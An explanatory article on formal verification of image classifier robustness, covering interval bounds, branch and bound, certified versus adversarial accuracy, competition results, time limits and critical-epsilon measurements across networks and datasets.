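# How the verified robustness of neural networks varies across models and datasets

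## What a verifier measures

Neural network verification tries to prove statements about how a trained network behaves on every input in some set, not just on tested inputs. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, which take in a picture and output one score per class, with the highest-scoring class as the answer. The usual statement is that, for a given network and picture, no change below a certain size will alter the answer. A verifier is a program that proves or refutes such statements. Researchers have run verifiers on networks of different sizes, on networks trained with different methods and on several collections of pictures, and the resulting robustness scores vary enormously. Each robustness score is a count of pictures that the verifier checked one at a time.

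*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy and colleagues, 2013) reported that networks that did well on new pictures still failed on altered copies that looked the same as the originals. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defined adversarial examples as inputs with a small but intentionally worst-case change, which makes the network give a wrong answer with high confidence. Szegedy and colleagues guessed that such inputs are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, yet that one lies close to virtually every test picture. If they are right, ordinary testing will miss these inputs.

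An attack is a program that searches for an adversarial example, typically by following the gradient of the network's error uphill. Finding one proves that the network is not robust on that input, but a failed attack doesn't prove that it is, because a better attack might still succeed. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) quotes Dijkstra's remark that "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". Verification tries to prove that no adversarial example exists.

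### The ε-ball and the query

A proof needs an exact meaning for "small change". The common convention puts every pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1 and fixes a radius ε. The ε-ball around a picture x then holds every picture x′ in which no pixel value has moved by more than ε:

B(x, ε) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i }

Mathematicians call the largest single change the ℓ∞ norm, and under that norm the "ball" is really a box.

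Image files store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255, so ε = 2/255 lets each pixel get brighter or darker by up to two grey levels. In a colour picture, the red, green and blue values can each change separately. Hardly anyone would notice the difference. But a colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 such values, and with five possible settings for each, the ball contains roughly 5³⁰⁷² storable pictures, far too many to test one by one.

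Researchers choose the radius according to the type of image. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025), a benchmark for training methods, uses 2/255 and 8/255 on small colour photographs but 0.1 and 0.3 on handwritten digits. A radius of 0.3 is about 76 grey levels, which is a visible change, though the digit usually stays legible.

Now write f_j(x′) for the score that the network gives class j, and y for the true class of x. The network is locally robust at x, with radius ε, if

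f_y(x′) > f_j(x′) for every x′ in B(x, ε) and every class j other than y.

The ball around a picture includes the picture itself, so a picture that the network already gets wrong fails this condition automatically. The condition can be expressed using the margin, which is the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class. The network is robust at x exactly when the smallest margin in the ball is above zero. Bunel and colleagues bring every query into this form by adding layers to the end of the network, so the verifier only has to find the sign of a minimum.

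A query can end with a proof that the condition holds, with a counterexample (an x′ in the ball that the network gets wrong), or with neither, because the verifier ran out of time or memory or its bounds were too loose to decide. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how the field's annual contest scores these outcomes. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an unsolved query earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. When two tools disagree, the one that reported a counterexample has to produce it, and the organisers run the network on it to check.

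An unsolved query does not show whether the picture is robust. The picture may be robust but hard to verify. Much of the confusion in comparing networks comes from treating "unsolved" as "not robust".

### Bounding the output with intervals

Interval bound propagation (IBP) takes the least computation of any way to cover infinitely many pictures at once, because it tracks ranges of values instead of individual pictures. It starts with a lower and an upper bound for every pixel and computes bounds for every neuron, layer by layer, through to the output. Most of the networks in these studies alternate weighted sums with the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0.

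In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues give the small example of the network y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where each input can be anywhere in [−1, 1].

- The sum x₁ + x₂ lies in [−1, 1] + [−1, 1] = [−2, 2].
- ReLU maps [−2, 2] to [0, 2].
- Subtracting that from 2 gives y in [0, 2].

So y is never below 0 for any of the infinitely many input pairs, and the proof took three lines. The bounds are also exact here, since the inputs (1, 1) give y = 0 and the inputs (0, 0) give y = 2. The method needs very little computation on large networks too. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) puts the total at about four ordinary evaluations of the network, whereas methods that use linear bounds need a number of evaluations that grows with the number of input values.

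The tradeoff is that IBP's bounds are loose. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0, but for x in [−1, 1], IBP gives each term the range [0, 1] and their difference the range [0 − 1, 1 − 0], or [−1, 1]. This happens because interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent, even though both depend on the same x. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) calls this the dependency problem. *ReluDiff* (2020), which compares two similar networks, gives a less artificial example. For x in [−1, 1], 2.1x − 2x equals 0.1x and stays within [−0.1, 0.1], but interval arithmetic gives [−4.1, 4.1], which is 41 times too wide.

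Suppose a classifier's margin is 0.4 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x). The true margin is 0.4 everywhere, so the network is robust. But IBP gives a lower bound of −0.6, so it can't establish that the network is robust. Real networks have thousands of neurons that all depend on the same pixels, and small errors in the bounds accumulate from layer to layer.

A tighter description of each ReLU improves the bound. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) describes the standard one, the triangle relaxation. For an input z in [−1, 1] and an output r, it replaces the ReLU curve with the triangle of points where r ≥ 0, r ≥ z and r ≤ (z + 1)/2. In the example, at x = 0, the triangle allows each of the two terms to be anything from 0 to 0.5. Their difference can therefore reach −0.5, and the lower bound on the margin improves from −0.6 to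 −0.1, which is still negative and so doesn't prove robustness. The paper also shows that even relaxations that treat many neurons jointly stay inexact for some ReLU networks, and that splitting the input region into pieces is one way to restore exactness.

### Branch and bound

Cutting into pieces is what the strongest verifiers do. The name for the method is branch and bound, and it's easiest to see on a toy network from Bunel and colleagues. The network has two inputs, each in [−2, 2], and two neurons:

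a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), b = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), y = −a − b.

The task is to prove that y is always greater than −5. Interval arithmetic puts x₁ + x₂ in [−4, 4], so a and b each lie in [0, 4] and y lies in [−8, 0]. This range is too wide to prove the claim. But y could reach −8 only if a and b were both 4 at the same time, which is impossible because a is positive only when x₁ + x₂ is positive and b only when it's negative.

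A verifier can split the problem on the sign of x₁ + x₂. Where the sum is zero or more, b is 0 and a is at most 4, so y is at least −4. Where the sum is zero or less, a is 0 and b is at most 4, so y is again at least −4. Every input belongs to one of these cases, so y is always above −5 and the property holds.

The neurons worth splitting are the unstable ones, those that are on for some inputs in the ball and off for others. A stable neuron behaves as a plain linear function (or as a constant 0) over the whole ball and causes no trouble. The general procedure repeats four steps:

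1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the current region.
2. If the bound is above zero, discard the region, because it can't contain a counterexample.
3. If some point in the region has a negative margin, stop and report it.
4. Otherwise pick an unstable neuron, split the region into the part where the neuron is on and the part where it's off, and return to step 1 for each part.

Splitting alone is not always enough. In the earlier example, 0.4 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), suppose the verifier splits at x = 0. On the negative side, both ReLU terms are 0 and the margin is exactly 0.4. On the positive side, both terms equal x, which ranges over [0, 1], and plain intervals still give a lower bound of −0.6. A method that keeps x as a symbol can cancel x − x and complete the proof. Practical verifiers therefore combine splitting with linear bounds or linear programming, as *Fast and Complete* (2020)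 describes. Once the splits have fixed every unstable neuron as active or inactive, the network is linear on each remaining piece, and a linear program can find the exact minimum there.

A verifier can also split the input box instead of splitting neurons. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) explains that any such split helps because the bounds get more precise on each part. Bunel and colleagues found input splitting very effective on small problems with few inputs but often inadequate on large networks, where the unstable neurons offer far more places to split than the inputs do.

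A network with k unstable neurons can have up to 2ᵏ pieces, one for each combination of on and off. Twenty unstable neurons give up to about a million pieces, and fifty give up to about 10¹⁵, which would take more than 35 years to check at a million per second. A verifier usually discards most pieces long before that, which is why the method can work. But *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) cites proofs that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network. Bunel and colleagues point out that the difficulty also depends on the radius. Widening the ball can add unstable neurons but never removes them, so the same network and picture may be easy to verify at one ε and infeasible at a larger one.

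A complete verifier will settle every query, given enough time and memory. Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks, and α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2025 competition, combines it with fast linear bounds on graphics processors. An incomplete verifier, such as IBP alone, is faster but may leave a query undecided however long it runs. Both kinds are sound, meaning that, barring bugs, they never declare a picture robust when it isn't. Other methods that give guarantees include Lipschitz bounds, which limit how fast the output can change, and randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over the network's predictions on noisy copies of the input.

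### Datasets and training methods

The studies mostly draw on five public collections of labelled pictures.

| Dataset | What the pictures show | Image size | Colour | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 28 × 28 | Grey | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles | 32 × 32 | Colour | 10 |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | Varies; researchers rescale, often to about 32 × 32 | Colour | 43 |
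| TinyImageNet | Everyday objects and animals | 64 × 64 | Colour | 200 |
| ImageNet | Everyday objects and animals | Varies; networks commonly take 224 × 224 | Colour | 1,000 |

An MNIST image has 784 input values, while an ImageNet image at the usual size has 150,528, and networks with larger inputs tend to have more neurons. This is one reason so much exact verification is still done on MNIST.

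The networks are trained in one of three ways. Standard training uses unaltered images. Adversarial training alters each image with an attack, such as FGSM (one step in the direction that raises the network's error) or PGD (several smaller steps), and trains the network to classify the altered image correctly. Certified training includes a verifier's bound, now usually an IBP bound, in the training loss so that the network is easier to prove robust.

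Adversarial and certified training both target the worst error anywhere in the ball. As Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos explain, adversarial training uses an attack, which can only find an error at or below the true worst case, while certified training uses a verifier's bound, which is at or above it. Some methods combine the two, such as MTL-IBP, which trains on a weighted average of a PGD loss and an IBP loss.

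### Critical ε and the accuracies

A query at a fixed ε shows whether the network is robust at that radius, unless the verifier returns no answer. The critical ε is a finer measurement. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, by Bosman, Berger and colleagues, defines it as the largest radius at which the network's answer on a correctly classified picture provably stays correct. Robustness at one radius implies robustness at every smaller one, so a series of queries can narrow down the value. If the verifier proves robustness at 0.003 and finds a counterexample at 0.005, the critical ε lies between them, and the paper records the safe value, 0.003.

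The proof at 0.003 covers no storable picture other than the original, because 0.003 is smaller than one grey level (1/255, or about 0.0039). The proof is about the function the network computes, which also accepts values between grey levels.

The verification gap is the distance between the largest radius with a proof and the smallest radius with a counterexample. If the verifier solves every query, the gap is one step of the search, 0.002 in this example. Unsolved queries between those two radii widen it. The critical ε values of many pictures form the network's robustness distribution, which shows whether most pictures have about the same tolerance or a few are very robust and many are fragile.

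Most papers report something simpler, a percentage at a fixed ε. Natural accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that the network gets right. Certified accuracy is the share that it gets right and that a verifier proves robust. Adversarial accuracy is the share on which a given attack finds no error. The quantity that everyone would like to know is the true robust accuracy, the share on which no error exists anywhere in the ball. These always fall in the same order:

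certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ adversarial accuracy ≤ natural accuracy

Verified accuracy can't exceed true robust accuracy, because a sound verifier proves robustness only for images that are robust. True robust accuracy can't exceed accuracy under attack, because no attack can succeed on a robust image, and an attack may also fail on some fragile ones. Accuracy under attack can't exceed ordinary accuracy, because an image that the network already gets wrong counts as an error without any attack. Maleki, Adibi and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, call the robust images that a verifier fails to prove false negatives, and note that nobody can observe them directly. We can only bound true robust accuracy, using a tighter verifier to raise the lower bound and a stronger attack to reduce the upper bound.

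A network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its adversarial accuracy, and the gap between the two varies by network. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, *CTBENCH* reports a certified accuracy of 93.80% and an adversarial accuracy of 94.30% for a network trained with IBP, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a percentage point. For a network trained with PGD, the adversarial accuracy is almost the same, 93.83%, but the certified accuracy is roughly zero, since the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The PGD network may be about as robust as the IBP network, or far less robust. Its certified accuracy can't settle which, because that score depends on both how robust a network is and how easy its robustness is to prove.

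Verified robustness scores also depend on which images are in the denominator. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues divide by the whole test set, so a misclassified image counts against the network. Bosman and colleagues exclude misclassified images, and they note that some other papers define robust accuracy that way too. Either choice is defensible, but it can change which method ranks higher. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, *CTBENCH* reports a natural accuracy of 48.51% and a certified accuracy of 35.28% for IBP training, and 54.28% and 35.41% for MTL-IBP. MTL-IBP is slightly ahead over the whole test set, but as a share of correctly classified images, IBP leads with 72.7% certified against 65.2% for MTL-IBP.

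## How the verifier and its time limit affect the score

Unsolved queries can reduce certified accuracy to almost zero, as they did for the PGD-trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3. *CTBENCH* reports an even wider gap between adversarial and certified accuracy at ε = 0.1, where its PGD-trained network had an adversarial accuracy of 98.97% and a certified accuracy of about 0%. Its IBP-trained network had a slightly lower adversarial accuracy, 98.27%, but a certified accuracy of 98.26%.

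The "about 0%" again rests on ten images, none of which the verifier, MN-BaB, could prove robust in the time allowed. Trying all 10,000 could have taken 10 million seconds, or about 116 days. But ten is a small sample. Even if MN-BaB could prove a quarter of the test images robust within the limit, it would fail on all ten randomly chosen images about 6% of the time. The result shows that proofs are rare for this network with this verifier and time limit, but it doesn't show that there are none.

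The same thing happened in all five settings that Mao and colleagues tested.

| Dataset and ε | PGD: certified | PGD: adversarial | IBP: certified | IBP: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | about 0% | 98.97% | 98.26% | 98.27% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | about 0% | 93.83% | 93.80% | 94.30% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | about 0% | 72.41% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | about 0% | 35.93% | 35.28% | 35.48% |
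| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | about 0% | 33.16% | 19.82% | 19.84% |

Only the IBP networks' true robust accuracy is known to within a narrow range. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it is about 56% for the IBP network, but for the PGD network it could be anywhere from near zero to 72.41%. The PGD network might therefore be up to about 16 points more robust than the IBP network, or more than 50 points less robust.

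The attack results are some evidence of robustness. Mao and colleagues used AutoAttack, a strong standard attack, on the PGD networks, and it failed on most MNIST images. But Kaulen and colleagues warn in their study of certified training that adversarially trained networks may still be vulnerable to stronger attacks.

### The same function can be harder to verify

A network can become harder to verify without any change in its robustness. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe ReluSplitter, a tool that deliberately makes networks harder to verify. It rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but some stable neurons become unstable, which gives a verifier more cases to split.

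A small example shows how such a rewrite is possible. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives a value z between 1 and 3, and the margin is ReLU(z) − z + 0.4. The neuron is always on, so ReLU(z) is just z, and a verifier that keeps z as a symbol finds a margin of 0.4. Now replace ReLU(z) with

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z).

This also equals z, so the margin is still 0.4 everywhere. But z − 2 ranges over [−1, 1], so both new neurons are unstable. At z = 2, the triangle relaxation allows each of them any value from 0 to 0.5, which reduces the lower bound on the margin to −0.1. A verifier that never splits can therefore prove the original network robust, but not the rewritten one.

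Certified training pushes in the opposite direction, while adversarial training gives the network no direct reason to be easy to verify.

### Turning unsolved queries into a range

Suppose a verifier runs on 100 inputs. It proves 60 robust, refutes 25 and leaves 15 unsolved, with misclassified inputs counted among the 25. If all the unsolved inputs are fragile, the true robust accuracy is 60%. If they are all robust, it is 75%. In general, for n inputs,

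proved / n ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ (proved + unsolved) / n.

Certified accuracy is only a lower bound on true robust accuracy. A second network with 65 inputs proved, 33 refuted and 2 unsolved would have a higher certified accuracy than the first, 65% against 60%. But its true robust accuracy would be between 65% and 67%, while the first network's could be anywhere from 60% to 75%, so we can't tell from these results which network is more robust.

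This happens with real networks too. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, contributed six networks trained with MTL-IBP to the 2026 edition. They use CNN-7, the standard convolutional architecture in certified training, or a wider version of it. For each network, the leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds per image on 10,000 test images. The first two percentage columns below come from Ladner and colleagues, and their sum is the top of the range.

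| Dataset and ε | Network | Certified accuracy | Unsolved | Range for true robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
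| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the ordinary CNN-7 leads the wide one by almost six points of certified accuracy. But the wide network has more than twice as many unsolved images, and its range of possible robust accuracy contains the ordinary network's range. The ranges also overlap in the other two pairs, even though certified training had already made these networks easier to verify.

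On CIFAR-10, the smaller radius left more images unsolved. A larger ball is harder to verify for any fixed network, but here a separate network was trained for each radius. Mao and colleagues mention a common criticism of IBP, that it regularises a network more strongly as the radius grows. This would make the network at 8/255 easier to verify, but with a much lower natural accuracy (57.19%, against 83.54% for the ordinary CNN-7).

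### Changing the verifier

The competition also shows that a score can change substantially with the verifier, even when the networks and properties stay fixed. The 2026 main track had 3,373 instances, covering image classifiers, controllers and other networks. α,β-CROWN produced 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Kaulen also entered SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline that runs a PGD attack and then tries linear bounds, without branching. It produced 544 proofs and 1,007 counterexamples.

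SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner, α,β-CROWN, but only 27% as many proofs. Some of that difference arises because SuperSimple took part in fewer benchmarks, 17 compared with 24 by Ladner and colleagues' count. Even so, using a weak verifier seems to reduce the number of proofs far more than using a simple attack reduces the number of counterexamples. Certified accuracy is therefore the more sensitive of the two scores to the choice of tool.

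A stronger verifier doesn't necessarily solve everything that a weaker one solves. In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) compared several complete verifiers on 79 networks, 38 for CIFAR and 41 for MNIST. They checked several robustness properties per network, using about one year of GPU time and 16 years of CPU time. No verifier was best on every instance. They measured how the verifiers complement each other with the Shapley value, which is the average improvement a verifier brings when it is added to each possible group of the others.

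They found the same pattern in results from the 2022 competition. Two tools, nnenum and PeregriNN, both performed competitively on fully connected networks, yet each solved many instances that the other did not. A proof from any sound verifier counts toward certified accuracy, so running a second verifier can raise the score. If two verifiers each prove 50 of 100 images, with 40 in common, running both raises certified accuracy from 50% to 60% without any change to the network.

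König and colleagues took the position of a practitioner who uses a tool without tuning it. Competition teams see the benchmarks beforehand and can tune their tools to them, so an ordinary user may get fewer proofs from the same software.

Some networks get no proofs because the verifier can't process them. König and colleagues found that most verifiers supported only ReLU networks. In 2026, α,β-CROWN also supported sigmoid and tanh functions and transformers, while Bright, a tool still under development, supported only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks. A difference in score between a ReLU network and a sigmoid network can therefore easily reflect what the verifier supports rather than how robust the networks are.

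### Changing the time limit

Unsolved queries take up most of the verification time because each one runs until the time limit. For the wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, the 1,433 unsolved images take about 398 hours. Cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds would reduce that to about 40 hours, but it would lose any proof that takes more than 100 seconds.

Kaulen and colleagues tested whether those lost proofs matter when comparing certified training methods. On CIFAR-10, cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds left the comparison unchanged. At ε = 2/255, the total verification time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP, and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR, another method that mixes attacks with IBP. Verification time fell by factors of 6.3 and 7.0 in these two cases, although the paper reports a saving of more than an order of magnitude. On Tiny ImageNet, keeping the comparison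 unchanged required a limit of 250 seconds per query.

A shorter time limit can only lower a network's certified accuracy, and the networks keep their ranking if they lose similar numbers of proofs. Similar losses are plausible here because all the training methods use IBP and the networks share an architecture. The same 100-second limit would be wrong for a comparison between PGD and IBP training, where even 1,000 seconds per image produced no proofs for one of the two.

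Kaulen and colleagues conclude that researchers should aim for networks that take little computation to verify, instead of using ever longer time limits to prove a few more images robust. This advice works well for ranking networks, but less well for someone who needs a guarantee for a particular image. Nearly 3,000 of the 60,000 queries on the six competition networks had no answer after 1,000 seconds.

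Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, chose a limit of five minutes because the number of instances α,β-CROWN solved in the 2025 competition levelled off after about that long. This supports the choice less than it seems to, because many runs in the competition had to stop before five minutes. According to the competition report by Kaulen and colleagues, the time limits within a benchmark could total at most six hours, which allows 100 instances only 216 seconds each. The number solved would therefore level off even if the verifier could have solved more with extra time.

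How much computation a time limit allows also depends on the hardware. Le and Cao wanted to match the competition's V100 graphics processor but didn't have one, so they used a quarter of a newer H100, which gave them roughly the same arithmetic speed. A full H100 would have allowed much more computation in the same five minutes.

### How benchmark sets choose their instances

Competition results list how many instances each tool solved on each benchmark, but they are hard to use for comparing networks because the instances are chosen to tell tools apart. Whoever proposes a benchmark picks the networks, inputs, radii and time limits, and often removes instances that any tool could solve. The participating teams then vote on which benchmarks enter the main track.

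The α,β-CROWN team's vision transformer benchmark uses CIFAR-10 at ε = 1/255. The team removed images on which a PGD attack with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts found an adversarial example, as well as images that a basic linear-bound method could easily verify. It then drew 100 of the remaining images for each network.

Suppose two networks are each tested on 1,000 images. For network A, 700 images are easy to prove, 100 are easy to attack and 200 are in between. For network B, 100 are easy to prove, 700 are easy to attack and 200 are in between. Filtering out the easy images leaves 200 for each network. If the verifier proves half of those, the solved counts are identical, but the certified accuracy is 80% for A and 20% for B.

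Other benchmarks filter differently. For CIFAR-100, the same team removed images that were easy to prove robust but kept some attackable ones (about 18% of the set) to catch tools that wrongly report robustness. The team filtered the images with the same linear-bound method it had used to train the networks, so these were not ordinary networks. For a power-grid benchmark, the proposers adjusted the perturbation size according to whether a PGD attack easily found a counterexample.

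Kaulen's benchmark is sensible for testing verifiers, but it goes furthest in removing the differences between networks. For each of the six networks in the table above, he took two images that α,β-CROWN had solved within 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that it had not solved. Every network therefore has 30% unsolved instances by design, although the rates on the full test sets range from 1.32% to 14.33%.

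The competition's points don't help compare robustness across benchmarks either, because each benchmark score is relative to the best tool on that benchmark. Even the ranking of tools depends on the scoring rule. NNV and nnenum would have swapped places under an alternative scheme that Kaulen and colleagues considered in 2025.

### Rounding errors and wrong verdicts

The range from the proved share to the proved plus unsolved share is valid only if the proofs and counterexamples are correct. Verifiers usually reason about exact real numbers, while computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of each operation. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with SoftSign, the activation function x / (1 + |x|). In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic,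 raising x from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the output from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994. A proof that assumes SoftSign never decreases is therefore not valid for the network as the computer runs it.

Rounding can also invalidate robustness proofs. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) efficiently found inputs to a pretrained network that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims. They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results.

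It's harder to say how often this happens by accident. Manino and colleagues wrote 912 test programs with known answers, from single activation functions to whole networks, and ran eight software verifiers on them. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong one on 3% and none on the rest, so about a fifth of their verdicts were wrong. But these were general-purpose checkers for C code, which struggle with anything larger than a single layer, so their error rate doesn't carry over to tools like α,β-CROWN.

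In a smaller check in the same paper, Manino and colleagues translated networks from the 2022 competition into C and reran the counterexamples that neural network verifiers had found. They could not reproduce the violation for two of the 208 violated properties. Rounding and other implementation details rarely mattered in this check.

In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted one incorrect result or missing counterexample for α,β-CROWN, 58 for nnenum and 94 for NeuralSAT. Agate, an early-stage tool, had 955, and its author reported a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its authors built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, finished second overall and isn't on the list of tools with incorrect results.

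These counts probably miss some false proofs. The organisers can expose one only if another tool finds a counterexample or the instance was built with a known answer. Two of the benchmarks help with this. SoundnessBench contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss, and SAT ReLU encodes logic puzzles with known answers. The vision transformer benchmark excludes most attackable images, so a tool that reported every image as robust might never be found wrong.

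The organisers also tightened the rules for counterexamples in 2026. Earlier editions allowed small violations of the input and output constraints, so one tool could prove a property, another could give a counterexample to it, and both could in principle count as correct. Now the input must lie exactly within the permitted region, and the organisers run the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its answer can't overturn another tool's proof.

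Unsolved queries seem to be a bigger problem than errors when comparing networks with a leading verifier. α,β-CROWN had one recorded error across the main track, but left as many as 14% of images unsolved on a single network. However, a false proof is worse than no answer for a user who relies on the guarantee for one image.

### What a comparison has to report

A comparison of networks should use the same inputs and the same ε for each network, and report how many inputs were proved robust, refuted or left unsolved. It should also include how the authors chose the inputs, whether misclassified ones count, the verifier and its settings, the time limit, the hardware and the attack. If the authors tried only a few inputs, as with the "about 0%" result, which came from ten inputs, they should give the number next to the percentage.

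Readers can use those counts to check whether a network's lead depends on the verifier. Network A is certain to be more robust than network B on the tested inputs only if A has more proved inputs than B has proved and unsolved inputs combined. The ordinary CNN-7's lead over the wide network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 does not meet this condition, because the ordinary network has 6,604 proved images and the wide network has 7,461 proved or unsolved.

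## Measuring the critical ε of existing networks

Even complete counts of proved, refuted and unsolved images describe a network at only one radius. A network with more robust images than another at ε = 0.01 may have fewer at ε = 0.04, and readers cannot tell this from the counts at 0.01. Measuring the critical ε of many images avoids this problem because it shows how many of them are robust at each radius.

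The idea goes back to at least 2017. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) used verification to check whether adversarial training works on MNIST, and found that it made small networks more robust to all attacks, including future ones. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, wrote the network as a set of linear constraints plus one on/off variable for each unstable neuron, and gave the problem to an optimisation program. For one MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1, they found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the others had none, which gave the classifier's exact robust accuracy.

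Tjeng and colleagues also defined the minimum adversarial distortion, the distance from an image to the nearest input that the network misclassifies. The network is robust at any radius below this distance, so it equals the critical ε. They counted a rise in either the average distortion or the robust accuracy at a fixed ε as an improvement, and noted that the minimum distortion can be found by binary search using a verifier for fixed radii.

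### The search

Bosman and colleagues applied this kind of search to networks that other researchers had already trained. They began with 15 fully connected MNIST networks, all with standard training, and dropped three that caused errors. For each of the remaining 12, they took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images and left out any that the network misclassified. This gave 1,147 training cases and 1,154 test cases, each pairing one image with one network.

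They allowed 200 possible radii, from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002. The search for each image ends at two neighbouring radii, one proved safe and one with a counterexample (0.003 and 0.005 in the earlier example), and they recorded the safe one.

If every query got an answer, binary search would need at most eight queries, because each answer halves the list of candidates. But each query had a limit of one CPU hour, and a query that times out rules out neither half. Bosman and colleagues therefore ran several queries at once. With two queries, the search might start near ε = 0.13 and ε = 0.27. A counterexample at 0.13 also lies in the larger ball, so the search can cancel the query at 0.27. Similarly, a proof at 0.27 makes the query at 0.13 unnecessary.

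Running two queries at once cut the average waiting time per image from 9,781 to 6,717 seconds but raised the CPU time from 10,162 to 12,750 seconds. The critical ε values were the same in every setting tested, including 4, 8 and 16 queries at once.

The search narrowed the verification gap to a single step of 0.002 in all but 61 of the 2,301 cases on these networks. In those 61, an unsolved query lay between the largest safe radius and the smallest broken one.

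However, measuring the 12 networks took 8,132 CPU hours with two queries running at a time, or about 11 months on a single processor core. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) made complete verification at a fixed radius 2.3 times faster on average by verifying similar images jointly, but a critical ε search would have to repeat the verification at many radii.

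### Networks that change places

The results for five of the 12 networks show how differently robustness can be spread across the images. The critical ε values in this table are for training images.

| Network | Test accuracy | Lowest critical ε | Mean critical ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| net | 99.6% | 0.013 | 0.042 |
| relu_4_1024 | 94.1% | 0.005 | 0.073 |
| net_256x4 | 99.0% | 0.001 | 0.072 |
| net_256x6 | 97.8% | 0.001 | 0.071 |
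| nn | 75.7% | 0.001 | 0.030 |

At ε = 0.012, a radius that many other studies use, net is robust on 100% of its correctly classified images and relu_4_1024 on 93%. At ε = 0.04, the figures are 49% for net and 66% for relu_4_1024, so if a study tested only one of these radii, its choice of radius would determine which network looked more robust.

The reversal remains when misclassified images are included. As a share of all 100 training images, net leads 99% to roughly 87% at ε = 0.012 and trails 49% to just over 60% at ε = 0.04.

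Averages can't settle which network is better, because the mean depends on radii that may not matter to the user. If R(ε) is the share of correctly classified images that are robust at radius ε, then

mean critical ε = ∫ R(ε) dε, taken over all radii from 0 upwards.

The mean critical ε is the area under the whole robustness curve. The high mean of relu_4_1024 comes from images that tolerate changes of 20 or 30 grey levels, and that extra tolerance doesn't help someone who is concerned about changes of three grey levels.

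For some pairs of networks, which one is more robust depends on the radius. Bosman and colleagues found that relu_4_1024 was more robust than net_256x6 below about 0.06 and less robust from about 0.08 upwards, but it was more robust than nn at every radius. They saw no clear relation between a network's lowest critical ε and its median. The ranking of images by robustness also differs between networks, so an image that is fragile for one may be fairly robust for another.

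### Training images and test images

Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference in critical ε between training images and new images for any of the 12 networks, although training pushes a network to get its training images right and so might be expected to make it more robust around them. They compared the two groups with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each group, the test plots a curve showing the share of images with a critical ε below each possible value, then measures the largest vertical distance between the two curves.

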